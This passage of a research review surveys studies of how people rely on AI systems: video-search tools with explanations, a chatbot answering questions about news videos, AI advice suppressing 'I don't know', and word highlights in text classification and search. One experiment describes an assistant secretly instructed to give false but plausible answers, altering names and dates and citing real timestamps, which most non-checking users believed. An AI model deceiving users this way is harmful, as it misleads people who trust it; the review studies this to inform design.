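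A bad start therefore made students better at the task but worse at judging the tool. After the last rule, students estimated how accurately the AI detected items such as carrots or pineapples. The researchers compared these estimates with the share of the AI's reported matches that were correct. Students who had encountered the AI's weaknesses first underestimated its strengths more than the others did, even though they had seen those strengths most recently. If the latest experience had mattered most, they would have underestimated those strengths less than the others did.

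The groups did not differ in their estimates for the AI's weaknesses. Nourani and colleagues suspect that students overlooked many of the failures. A search usually returned a short list of matches and a long list of other videos. Students could check the matches for false alarms fairly quickly, but to find an activity the AI had missed, they had to open video after video from the longer list.

### Anchoring and automation bias

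Nourani and colleagues attribute the errors to anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to give early information too much weight in later judgements. Automation bias can cause errors of omission, where a person overlooks something because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it.

Students can make both kinds of error when checking the pineapple rule. Suppose the staff used pineapple on four days, which breaks the rule, but the AI finds it on only three. A student who counts three weekdays and moves on makes an error of omission. Now suppose the staff used it on three days, but the AI mistakes another fruit for pineapple on a fourth. A student who reports a violation, even though the video plainly shows the other fruit, makes an error of commission.

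Anchoring would explain why the order of the rules mattered. Students who began with carrots found the AI's lists reliable, so they had little reason to check them carefully when they came to pineapples, whereas those who began with pineapples had already learned to check.

This account fits the results, but the researchers inferred over-reliance from wrong answers rather than measuring reliance directly. They could not calculate an agreement rate because the AI never gave a verdict on a rule. The account also requires the extra errors to fall on the AI's weak points, and the analysis cannot show whether they did because it pooled the rules.

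Tiredness could have produced the same result. Students who saw the AI's strengths first did not reach the rules it handled badly until the end, when they may have been checking less carefully. An extra group could have tested this by working through four rules without the AI before using it on the ones it handled badly. If tiredness was the cause, this group would also have made more errors, despite having no good first impression of the AI.

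The evidence that students relied more on themselves after a bad start is mixed. They reported using the explanations less (F(1,156) = 4.76, η² = .030), but this test probably overstates the evidence. Only 54 students saw explanations, and each rated three kinds, but the analysis treats the 162 ratings as if they came from different people. Self-reports may also be inaccurate. In the computer logs, students who saw the tool's weaknesses first did not run measurably fewer searches than the others, which does not fit well with the idea that they gave up on the tool.

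Later work on generative AI gives another reason not to infer reliance from people's opinions of a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people used the AI less after seeing more errors. Whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks affected how well people expected the AI to perform, but did not significantly affect their reliance.

### More confidence without more understanding

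The students also looked at four video frames for each of three searches, predicted whether the AI would count each frame as a match, and marked their confidence as high or low. Students who had seen explanations got an average of 59.9% of the 12 predictions right, and those who had not seen any averaged 60.1%. Random guessing would average about 50%.

The sample was large enough that this null result makes a true difference of more than about five percentage points unlikely. The scores also varied little more than they would by chance. If every student had the same 60% chance of being right on each frame, the standard deviation would be about 0.14. It was 0.127 with explanations and 0.148 without. So there is little sign that explanations gave even a minority of students a real grasp of the system.

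But explanations did make students more confident in their predictions (F(1,106) = 4.12, η² = .035). The effect depended on the order of the rules (F(1,106) = 5.20, η² = .047) and came mainly from students who saw the weaknesses first. Among them, those with explanations were more confident than those without (p < .01). Without explanations, a good first impression also raised confidence (p < .05).

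The students who had seen the AI fail early and had no explanations were less confident than each of the other three groups. They predicted the AI's output about as well as the others did, so their lower confidence was probably more accurate. Explanations seem to have removed this useful caution without improving students' knowledge of the AI.

Nourani and colleagues describe the higher confidence as overconfidence, and suggest that explanations can make people think they understand a system when they do not. Because a rating of "high" confidence does not correspond to a particular probability, we cannot tell from the data exactly how confident the students should have been. The comparison between groups is more reliable, since the groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy.

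A journal version, *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), uses the same data and adds some analysis. It separates predictions about the AI's strengths from those about its weaknesses and finds the same pattern of confidence in both. The researchers also hypothesize that searches dropped because students with explanations needed fewer of them to reach the same accuracy.

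There are other possibilities. Students who felt surer of themselves may have stopped searching sooner, or the more informative thumbnails may have saved them a few searches. Whatever the reason, the total time did not fall significantly. (The journal version reports the search test twice, once as F(1,110) = 4.30 and once as F(1,106) = 4.94. Only the latter fits both the 110 participants and the effect size printed beside it.)

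Nourani and colleagues' tests do not support their conclusion in the journal version that explanations reduced over-reliance after a good start and led to a more accurate picture of the AI. The order of the rules affected errors whether or not students had explanations, and explanations improved neither the accuracy estimates nor the predictions.

### Early experience and what people bring with them

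Students were randomly assigned to an order, so the effects of order came from something that happened during the session. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) draws on an older model that divides learned trust into the expectations a person has before using a system and the trust that changes while they use it. The kitchen experiment varied students' experience during use. It reports no trust questionnaire from before or after the session, so it can't show the effect of prior trust.

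A designer can choose which examples new users see in a tutorial, though not how trusting those users already are. Nourani and colleagues suggest starting with examples that mostly show the system's strengths, but including some errors and explaining why they happen. They did not test such a tutorial.

People's expertise can also determine whether they form a first impression at all. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a species label and a highlighted explanation. An expert had prepared the labels and explanations to imitate an AI, and 19 of the labels were right. Some participants saw all the correctly labeled pictures first, while others saw all the mislabeled ones first. Everyone rated their trust after every five pictures.

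The order affected average trust only among people who had studied entomology. Those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust that barely recovered, and only 8 of these 27 people said it had risen a little. Novices trusted the system in either order and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not recognize the mistakes. The kitchen students could recognize a pineapple, so they were closer to the position of the experts, at least when they opened the videos.

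Other studies differ on whether early errors do the most damage. In the two experiments of *When Algorithms Err*, an early error reduced reliance, while a late one reduced it only temporarily. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases and found that trust fell after both early and late errors.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that late errors reduced trust more than early ones. Their 364 participants saw an AI label 14 images, with a single false alarm at the start, at the end, at a random point or not at all. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.11 after an early error, 3.01 after a late one and 2.72 when the late error was severe. Participants rated their trust right after the last image, when a late error was still fresh but an early one had been followed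 by 13 correct answers.

The length of the bad start may explain part of the disagreement, since the kitchen students met four troublesome rules in a row and the entomologists met 21 wrong labels. Tolmeijer and colleagues studied 201 people who used a house-search assistant in three sessions over a week. They found that first impressions were influential, but that trust could recover when accurate sessions followed a faulty one.

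The journal version proposes a broader scheme for such results, in which long-term experience, such as expertise and past use of other AI tools, influences recent experience in the same session, which in turn influences what the person is doing now. The researchers based this scheme on their own findings and a selection of other studies, and have not tested it as a whole.

### Why the single-query gain did not return

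In the earlier study, participants answered one question about one video at a time, and accurate explanations made them faster and more accurate. The two experiments used similar explanations from similar systems but differed in many other ways.

| | Single-query task | Kitchen-rule task |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did an activity happen in one video? | Did the staff follow a rule across 30 videos? |
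| What the AI provided | An answer to the question | Lists of videos for the person to interpret |
| AI's mistakes | 4 of 20 answers | Concentrated in 4 of the 9 rules |
| Feedback | Correct answer after every response | None described |
| Participants | 156 paid online workers | 110 students, for course credit |
| Answers per person | 20 | 9 |

The accuracy results may not conflict. The kitchen experiment collected only nine answers per person, so it could easily have missed a gain of 3.4 points like the one in the single-query task. If students got about three quarters of the rules right and their scores differed only by chance, a true gain of that size would have reached significance about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because the papers give the error rates only in plots. Real differences between students would have made such a gain even harder to detect.

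A small sample is a less convincing explanation for the missing time saving, because the saving was very large in the single-query task. The difference between the tasks explains it better. With a single video, most of the task is finding the relevant part, and a segment bar shows where to look. In the kitchen task, students also had to turn a rule into searches, choose which videos to open and combine what they found. Segment bars help only after someone opens a video, so they can't point to one that the AI wrongly left off the list of matches.

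The AI's mistakes probably mattered too. In the single-query task, accuracy rose only because people accepted more of the AI's right answers. The kitchen task had less room for this gain because almost half its rules dealt with things the AI handled badly.

Feedback is a less likely cause. It could have taught people when to believe the explanations, but in the single-query study, people who saw explanations predicted the AI's answers no better than the black-box group, which received the same feedback.

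The samples may also have contributed, since students working unsupervised for course credit may have put less effort into reading explanations than paid workers did, although neither study tested this. Participants in both studies had no special training, so neither result is good evidence about people who review footage for a living.

Nourani and colleagues had replaced the single-query tool partly because it had shown no differences in how well people understood the AI. They believed people needed to explore the system freely and at their own pace. The kitchen task let participants do this, but explanations still did not help them predict what the AI would do.

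## Asking a chatbot about videos without watching them

The kitchen tools showed users the footage, and their segment bars led people to watch it. A chatbot that has processed a video can answer a question about it in one sentence, so the user may never open the video. How well people use such answers depends largely on when they decide to check them against the video.

In March 2026, Møller and colleagues published an experiment on what people do when the video that would confirm or refute a chatbot's answer is one click away. The participants were 917 crowd workers in the US and UK. The experiment did not vary explanations, so it can't show whether they help.

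### Three news events and three assistants

Participants answered questions about the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympics and the 2023 implosion of the Titan submersible. Each topic had one round of three questions, and participants gave 8,253 answers in all. A typical question was how long after the Louvre opened the robbery took place (30 minutes). Participants typed their answers, and three language models graded each one by majority vote.

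Some participants got short clips of roughly 30 to 70 seconds. Others got longer ones, though even these lasted only between one and a half and just over three and a half minutes. Within each length there were three groups of about 150 people:

- One group had only the videos.
- Another could also question a helpful assistant, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in all three rounds.
- The last group had the same helpful assistant for two rounds, but in the third it followed hidden instructions to give false, plausible answers.

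For the deceptive round, the researchers instructed the model to change numbers, names and dates, never hedge, and cite real moments and timestamps from the video but draw wrong conclusions from them. They graded the assistant's answers as correct between 84% and 97% of the time when it was meant to be helpful. In the deceptive round, its answers were correct 8% of the time with short videos and 10% with long ones. Participants learned of the deception only at the end of the study.

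### Accuracy, time and confidence

Møller and colleagues split the answers by whether the person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. The helpful assistant raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points among people who had watched it and by 27 to 35 points among people who had not, nearly closing the gap between the two groups. With the deceptive assistant, accuracy fell to about 20% among people who had not watched and dropped far less among those who had. The researchers report that the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by 29.1 points with short videos and 32.5 with long ones, and they attribute most of the drop to people who skipped the video.

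A score of 20% is not far above the assistant's own 8% to 10%, so most people who skipped the video had probably adopted its answer. Distrust alone would not have helped them much, because this was not a yes-or-no task. Someone who doubted that the robbery began two hours after opening time still had to find out when it did begin.

The assistant also saved time, especially with longer videos. People with an assistant were 8%, 17% and 15% faster than the group that had only the videos over the three rounds with short clips, and 17%, 30% and 37% faster with long ones. When the assistant turned deceptive, people using it were 1.5% slower than the video-only group with short clips but still 24% faster with long ones. Møller and colleagues suggest that some people became suspicious and spent time checking.

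Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. A ceiling effect can't explain why it didn't drop, because ratings that high had plenty of room to fall. People who had just answered several questions wrongly were about as confident as people who had answered them correctly, so a designer could not have used their confidence to detect the problem.

Text search shows a similar pattern. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), people who searched with a language model finished faster than those who used a traditional search engine. Their decisions were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

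Participants received the deceptive answers after two rounds of good ones, much as some students in the kitchen study saw the AI's strengths before its weaknesses. Møller and colleagues stress that their result reflects a sudden failure after good answers had built trust. No group used the deceptive assistant first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from the earlier good answers.

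### Who went to the video

The table shows the share of answers in each of the three rounds for which the person watched the relevant segment, either before or after asking the assistant. The shares come from the published counts of what people did for each question.

| Group | Short videos, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 | Long videos, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 79% → 81% → 78% | 73% → 72% → 70% |
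| Helpful throughout | 63% → 52% → 45% | 43% → 37% → 30% |
| Deceptive in round 3 | 60% → 49% → 51% | 44% → 34% → 36% |

People watched less each round when they had a helpful assistant, whereas without an assistant, they watched about as often at the end as at the start. Watching less is not necessarily over-reliance, because if an assistant is right nine times in ten and the stakes are low, watching three minutes of video to confirm each answer may not be worth the trouble.

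This decline stopped when the assistant became deceptive, but it barely reversed. When people asked the assistant before opening the video, they then watched the relevant segment 27% of the time with short clips, up from 15% when the assistant was still helpful. With long clips, the rate rose from 14% to 20%. Some people evidently noticed that something was wrong, but most did not watch the relevant segment.

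### Why the watched and unwatched groups are hard to compare

Watching the segment probably protected people from the deceptive assistant, since the segment contained the answer. But participants chose whether to watch, so the difference in accuracy between those who watched and those who didn't is not a reliable estimate of how much protection watching gave. The people who watched may have been more careful, more interested in the topic or more sceptical of chatbots, and might have answered more accurately even without watching.

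Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that checking is largely a personal habit. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three of them, and could search the web freely. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. For every question, 82 people visited at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 never visited one. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked. People who reported more trust in chatbots checked such pages less often, but they filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so the chatbot's mistakes could have affected the trust they reported.

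Another problem with the video experiment is that the assistant changed who watched. In the final round with long videos, people watched the relevant segment for 70% of answers without an assistant but only 30% with a helpful one. The people who still watched were probably not typical of those who would have watched without an assistant. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that researchers distort their estimates when they split the data by something the experiment could have affected.

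An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 70 of 100 people watch when they have no assistant. Thirty of them are very attentive and get 95% of questions right, and the other 40 get 80% right, for an average of about 86%. If everyone then gets an assistant and only the 30 attentive people still watch, the average among watchers rises to 95%, a gain of nine points, even though the assistant has not improved any watcher's answers. The measured gain among watchers was 3 to 7 points, so a change in who watched could account for all of it.

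The bias is harder to predict with the deceptive assistant. Some people watched the video because an answer looked odd, and these people may have been good at spotting errors in general, which would make watching look more protective than it is. But people may also have checked mostly on questions they found hard, which would make watching look less protective than it is.

None of this affects comparisons between whole groups, because the researchers decided who got which assistant. The time savings and stable confidence are therefore more reliable findings than any figure for watchers or non-watchers alone. Selection also can't easily explain the large losses among people who skipped the video, since they had no evidence besides the deceptive assistant's wrong answers.

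### What a pointer to the segment might change

Møller and colleagues did not test a marker like the kitchen system's segment bars, so any claim about how one would have affected their results is an inference.

After asking the deceptive assistant about a long video, people opened the video to check 84 answers, but for 22 of these they never reached the relevant segment. A marker linking to that segment would probably have helped in many of those 22 cases. For another 231 answers, people never opened the video. A marker might have persuaded some of them to check, because checking would have taken seconds instead of minutes.

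Some direct evidence suggests that pointing people to segments helps them find things. *VideoTrail* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that divides a YouTube video into a tree of titled, clickable segments. Sixteen people answered four questions about one 35-minute video with the extension and four about another with ordinary YouTube. They were about 12 percentage points more accurate with the extension and 50 seconds faster in total. YouTube's own AI chat was available in the comparison, but only three people tried it. The study did not test wrong AI answers, and the extension also supplied summaries and search, so the links alone may not account for the gain.

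The summaries could even discourage people from checking the videos. One participant said of the text on the segments, "I don't even need to click on the video." If the text beside a link seems to answer the question, people may treat the link as proof and never follow it.

The links can also be wrong. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) checked 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. The cited video failed to support between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims, depending on the subject and on which of three language models judged them. The models worked mainly from transcripts. When one was also given the footage for a sample of claims, it found support for roughly a quarter of those previously marked as unsupported, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

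Most of the unsupported claims exaggerated the video's content or added a precise detail, such as a date or a name, that was not in it, rather than contradicting it. A pointer is poorly suited to catching that kind of error. If the assistant's answer is that the robbery took exactly seven minutes and the linked clip only shows the thieves leaving, nothing in the clip conflicts with the answer. The viewer would have to go through the whole video to establish that the figure is missing.

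Software could do some of the checking. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that makes the model attach a timestamp to every claim. The system then takes the matching frame from the original video and has a second model describe it without seeing the claim. Another model judges whether the description supports the claim. If it doesn't, the system can try neighbouring frames before marking the claim as unverified. It shows the user the frame either way. However, descriptions of still frames cannot confirm what someone in the video only said aloud, so this method would not work for many of the questions about news clips.

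A correct pointer would therefore probably reduce the harm from a deceptive assistant but not remove it. The kitchen results are another reason for caution, because accurate segments made people faster but didn't help them catch more of the AI's errors. Møller and colleagues' deceptive assistant already had instructions to mention real timestamps, though following a timestamp in a sentence takes more effort than using a bar that starts the video in the right place.

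An experiment could test the idea by giving links to a random half of participants. This would also provide a better estimate of what watching does:

effect of watching = (accuracy with links − accuracy without links) ÷ (share who watch with links − share who watch without links)

If links raised the share of answers that people checked by watching the video from 36% to 56%, and raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, the estimated gain in accuracy from watching would be 10 ÷ 20, or 50 percentage points, for the answers that people checked only because they had a link. The calculation assumes that links affect accuracy only by getting people to watch. It would fail if a link made a wrong answer look more credible to people who never clicked on it.

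### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an answer about a video can watch the video. When no source is available, it may be sensible to give no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, July 2026).

All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. In the later ones, they saw a recorded wrong answer from the model. They could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

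The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the columns with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" paid nothing.

| Experiment | No AI | AI advice | No AI, money at stake | AI advice, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
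| 2: confidence rated after each question | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: payment rule repeated at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The effect was large every time, whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it. Across the groups without money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

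Money helped a little. In the second and third experiments, people with something to lose asked for advice less often, and in all three experiments that used payments, they gave more correct answers when AI advice was available. But they still answered far too often. Under these payments, somebody who thinks they have a probability p of being right should expect to gain

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

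by answering, which is positive only if p is above 50%. In the third experiment, people with AI advice were right on 16% of questions, declined 8% and so got 76% wrong, for an average loss of 6 cents a question. People without AI lost about half a cent.

Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when AI advice was available without payments, whereas Møller and colleagues saw no change in their video experiment. This is probably because their comparison group could watch the videos and was already confident. People trying to remember a detail of a film had good reason to be unsure, and the AI's answer removed that doubt.

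### What the extra option reveals

Most of the experiments described so far forced people to commit to an answer. That hides part of what an AI does to judgement, as the third experiment shows when its results without payments are set out in full:

| | No AI | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 11% |
| "I don't know" | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% |

Wrong answers rose by 47 points, while correct answers fell by 17 and "I don't know" fell by 30. Nearly two thirds of the rise in wrong answers therefore corresponds to fewer people declining to answer, though these are differences between groups and don't show how any one person would have changed. If everyone had been required to answer, those who didn't know would have had to guess, and most of their guesses would have been wrong with or without AI. The study would then have detected the loss of correct answers but missed most of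 the rise in errors.

The option to decline also changes what over-reliance means. A person who has no idea but must answer loses nothing by copying the AI, so a forced-choice study can count a reasonable guess as over-reliance. When people can decline, accepting a wrong answer is a stronger sign that they believed it, particularly if errors cost them money.

But abstention is an imperfect measure of doubt, because Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know". Some of these entries may have come from people who could not be bothered to think and would have copied the AI's answer if they had seen one. For them, the AI's answer would have been an easier way to finish, and would not have changed how much they thought they knew.

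The advice was also almost always wrong. This was necessary to rule out sensible delegation, but it meant that under-reliance could not be measured. When an assistant is right 90% of the time, a person who stops saying "I don't know" and accepts its answers is usually making a good decision, and one who keeps saying "I don't know" is relying on it too little. To tell these cases apart, a study has to mix right and wrong advice and record how often people say "I don't know" after each kind.

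Møller and colleagues' video experiment included such a mixture across its three rounds, but its graders marked blank answers as incorrect. A participant who distrusted the deceptive assistant and left the answer blank therefore received the same score as one who believed it.

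## Sorting and searching text with highlighted words

Most people can read a film review in seconds, while checking an answer about a video can take minutes. So highlighting a few words in a review saves little searching, but it can still speed people up by hinting at the answer.

In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) tested such highlights with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories in one task and marked IMDb film reviews as positive or negative in the other. Each text appeared either plain or with three highlighted words, which came from a model that had classified the same texts. Workers never saw the model's answer.

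The control group therefore had no AI, rather than a black-box version. If the highlights helped, they may have done so by giving the answer away, since someone who sees "hilarious" and "fabulous" in yellow has little need to read the rest of the review.

### How LIME and COVAR choose words

The model was simple even for 2019. It gave every word a weight for each category, added up the weights of the words in a text and chose the category with the highest total, ignoring word order. It was right about 86% of the time on books and 87% on film reviews.

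Schmidt and Biessmann compared two ways of choosing the three words. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, works on one text at a time:

1. It makes 2,500 copies of the text and deletes random words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the words that remain.
4. It highlights the three words with the most influence in that formula.

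COVAR, named after covariance, starts from the whole collection. For each category, it calculates how closely each word's presence goes together with the model's predictions of that category:

word's score for a category = sum over all texts of (word's weight in the text × model's prediction for the category)

To explain a text, COVAR takes the category the model predicts as most likely, multiplies each word's score by its weight in the text, and highlights the three words with the highest results.

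LIME and COVAR can highlight different words. Suppose the model recognizes bad reviews by the word "waste" and gives no weight to "boring", but the two words often appear together. LIME should not highlight "boring", because deleting it does not change the model's output. COVAR may highlight both words, since both are common in reviews that the model calls negative. Its highlights can therefore have lower veracity than LIME's but make more sense to a reader. COVAR was also about 53 times faster to compute.

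### Gains in accuracy and speed

Nine workers labelled each text, and each of them saw one of the three versions at random.

| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: accuracy | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books: seconds per text | 8.67 | 8.10 | 8.12 |
| Film reviews: accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Film reviews: seconds per text | 8.91 | 7.18 | 6.66 |

The effects on accuracy and time were statistically significant in both tasks but larger for film reviews, where a single word often shows whether the reviewer liked the film. COVAR highlights cut the time per review by a quarter, so workers could label about a third more reviews in the same time.

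Neither task produced complementary performance. With the better highlights, workers sorted 66% of the books correctly, while the model alone sorted 86% correctly. Three highlighted words convey only part of what the model computed, and workers would have done far better if they had seen its answers and copied them. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, where workers sorted 84.5% correctly and the model 87%.

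### Agreement in bits per second

Schmidt and Biessmann combined speed and agreement in one number, the information transfer rate:

information transfer rate = mutual information between the person's labels and the model's labels ÷ average response time

Mutual information measures how much one set of labels reveals about the other. The formula adds up, over every combination of a person's label h and a model's label m,

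p(h, m) × log₂ [p(h, m) ÷ (p(h) × p(m))]

where p is the share of texts with that label or combination. Suppose the model calls 50 of 100 reviews positive and 50 negative, and the person agrees on 40 of each. Two combinations then have a share of 0.4 and two have a share of 0.1, so the mutual information is

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.28 bits per review

At 80% agreement and 8 seconds per review, the rate is 0.035 bits per second. If agreement rises to 90% at the same speed, the mutual information becomes 0.53 bits per review and the rate almost doubles, to 0.066 bits per second. Full agreement would give 1 bit per review, and random labels would give 0.

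COVAR highlights raised the rate from 0.156 to 0.189 bits per second for books and from 0.020 to 0.072 for film reviews. In a separate check with books, highlighting random words lowered the rate by 4.5%, so the gains depended on which words were highlighted.

The rate measures useful work when it is calculated with the correct labels instead of the model's. For film reviews, this version rose from 0.028 to 0.060, so Schmidt and Biessmann concluded that explanations more than doubled productivity. The number of reviews workers got right per minute rose less, from about 5.3 to 7.6, an increase of 45%. The rate in bits grows faster because mutual information rises steeply with accuracy.

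### How fast agreement can hide over-reliance

Like the agreement rate, the information transfer rate does not depend on whether the model is right. The table compares two invented users of a model that is 87% accurate on evenly balanced reviews. One copies the model's answer in 3 seconds, while the other takes 6 seconds and gets every review right.

| | Copies the model | Always right |
|---|---|---|
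| Agreement with the model | 100% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 100% |
| Bits per second, model's labels | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Bits per second, correct labels | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Trust coefficient | 2.3 | 0.44 |

By the first rate, the copier scores more than four times as high as the person who makes no mistakes. Their scores are almost equal even by the rate based on correct labels, because the copier's speed makes up for the errors.

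Schmidt and Biessmann saw this danger and proposed the measure in the last row to detect it:

trust coefficient = rate with the model's labels ÷ rate with the correct labels

A value above 1 means that people's labels follow the model's labels more closely than the true ones. Contrary to what Schmidt and Biessmann write, the coefficient does not reflect how long people take to decide, because both rates are divided by the same response time, which cancels out. Despite its name, it does not measure trust either, since it can be calculated for workers who never saw the model and so could not have trusted it.

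For film reviews, the coefficient was 0.71 without highlights, 0.96 with LIME and 1.22 with COVAR. For books, it stayed close to 0.95 in all three versions.

In a balanced yes-or-no task, agreement and accuracy differ only when the model is wrong, because a person then either repeats its mistake, which counts as agreement, or avoids it, which counts as accuracy. If people's errors fall evenly on both labels, the coefficient therefore exceeds 1 when they repeat more than half of the model's mistakes. A coefficient just below 1, like LIME's, is not reassuring, since people may still be repeating almost half of them.

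If the model was about 87% accurate on these reviews, the published rates imply that workers without highlights made the same mistake as the model on roughly a third of the reviews it got wrong, and workers with COVAR highlights did so on roughly 60%. The first figure cannot reflect over-reliance, because those workers had no AI, and some reviews mislead both people and models. But the increase must come from the highlights.

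In the same comparison, workers' agreement with the model's right answers rose from about 80% to 91%. Their accuracy went up because the model was right far more often than it was wrong.

### Highlights beside a visible verdict

The following year, Schmidt and Biessmann ran an experiment with Timm Teubner, described in *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?* Two hundred people classified short texts as positive or negative, with a financial incentive to be right. They could see the AI's verdict on each text. Depending on the group, they also saw the most relevant words highlighted, a confidence score such as 65% or 98%, both or neither. The group that saw neither had a true black-box version.

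More transparency made people follow the AI less often, and they made more mistakes as a result. In many cases, the AI was right but its confidence score was low, and people who saw the score overruled the AI's verdict. This is often a poor choice because, if the scores are accurate, a verdict with 65% confidence has a 65% chance of being right. Overruling it makes sense only for someone who would be right more often than that on similar texts.

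People also failed to spot many of the AI's errors. They made up to six times as many mistakes by following wrong predictions as by ignoring right ones. So although people relied on the AI less, their reliance was not better calibrated. They had become warier of the AI in general, or at least of its low-confidence answers, without learning to recognize its mistakes.

Differences between the control groups help reconcile the two experiments. In the 2019 experiment, people without highlights received nothing from the model, so even a weak hint could help them. In the 2020 experiment, everyone already had the model's verdict, so the extra information could only change how they used it. The 2020 result is less informative about highlights alone, because the clearest explanation for what went wrong involves the confidence scores.

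### Single words or whole sentences

If highlights help by hinting at the answer, highlighting whole sentences might help more than highlighting single words, since a word can mislead out of context. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared the two with crowd workers in *More Than Words*. One task again used film reviews, and in the other, people judged whether a Wikipedia article was promotional or neutral in tone. The highlights covered about a tenth of each text and came from BERT, an early neural language model that was almost always right on these texts.

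| | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: accuracy | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Film reviews: total time in seconds | 2,111 | 2,084 | 2,104 |
| Wikipedia: accuracy | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Wikipedia: total time in seconds | 2,292 | 3,134 | 2,047 |

Highlighted words and highlighted sentences both lowered accuracy on film reviews, the task in which they had raised it two years earlier. The differences among the three groups were significant (p = .001). On Wikipedia articles, accuracy was highest with highlighted sentences, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = .19). Accuracy was higher with sentences than with words in both tasks, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The accuracy data therefore do not support Zafar and colleagues' conclusion that sentences work significantly better.

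Distraction is the more likely cause of the loss on film reviews. Over-reliance cannot explain it, because anyone who had followed the nearly perfect model would have scored close to 100%. Unaided workers were right 87% of the time, compared with 78% in 2019, so workers needed hints less. Those given highlights also had more marked text to look at, because a tenth of a long review is usually many more than three words. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights do less for people who find the task easy.

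### Explaining a page of search results

Unlike a classifier, a search engine ranks documents by how well they seem to match a query, and the user decides which to open. In *Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust*, Ramos and Eickhoff (2020) added a coloured bar to each result to explain its rank.

Their engine used BM25, a standard ranking formula from the 1990s that scores a document by adding up points for each word of the query. A word adds more points if it is rare in the collection and appears often in the document, with an adjustment for the document's length. Each bar showed the total and how much of it came from each word. Someone searching for "wing flutter speed" could see, for example, that a paper ranked highly almost entirely because of "speed". Such a bar has perfect veracity because it shows the calculation that produced the ranking.

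Ramos and Eickhoff gave each of three versions of the engine to 50 people. Everyone searched a collection of aerospace papers to learn about the structural problems of high-speed aircraft, then took a quiz. Those who failed could search again and retake the quiz up to three times.

| | Titles only | Titles and abstracts | Titles, abstracts and bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average session | 85.9 seconds | 70.7 seconds | 67.6 seconds |
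| Average survey rating (out of 5) | 3.25 | 3.09 | 3.79 |

The middle column is the right comparison for the version with bars because it differs only in lacking them. The bars saved about 3 seconds, or 4%. Ramos and Eickhoff report this difference as significant, but it is much smaller than the 15-second difference between the two versions without bars.

People scored no higher on the quiz with bars and needed no fewer attempts. Ramos and Eickhoff dropped anyone who failed four times, so these figures would not show a difference in outright failures.

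The evidence on trust is mixed. People with bars agreed more strongly than people with abstracts that the rankings reflected how trustworthy the results were (p < .001), but not significantly more than people with only titles. Agreement that the results were "an accurate representation of the truth" did not differ significantly between the version with bars and either of the others. A bar can accurately show matching words even when a paper is unsound, and the experiment did not plant bad results for people to reject, so any extra trust could have been deserved or undeserved.

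Searchers seem to care more about whether a result is reliable than about how it matches their query. Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, interviewed 12 people without a technical background. When asked what would improve their searches, participants wanted page previews, publication dates and signs that a source was credible. None brought up ranking explanations unprompted, and two did not fully understand the idea even after seeing examples.

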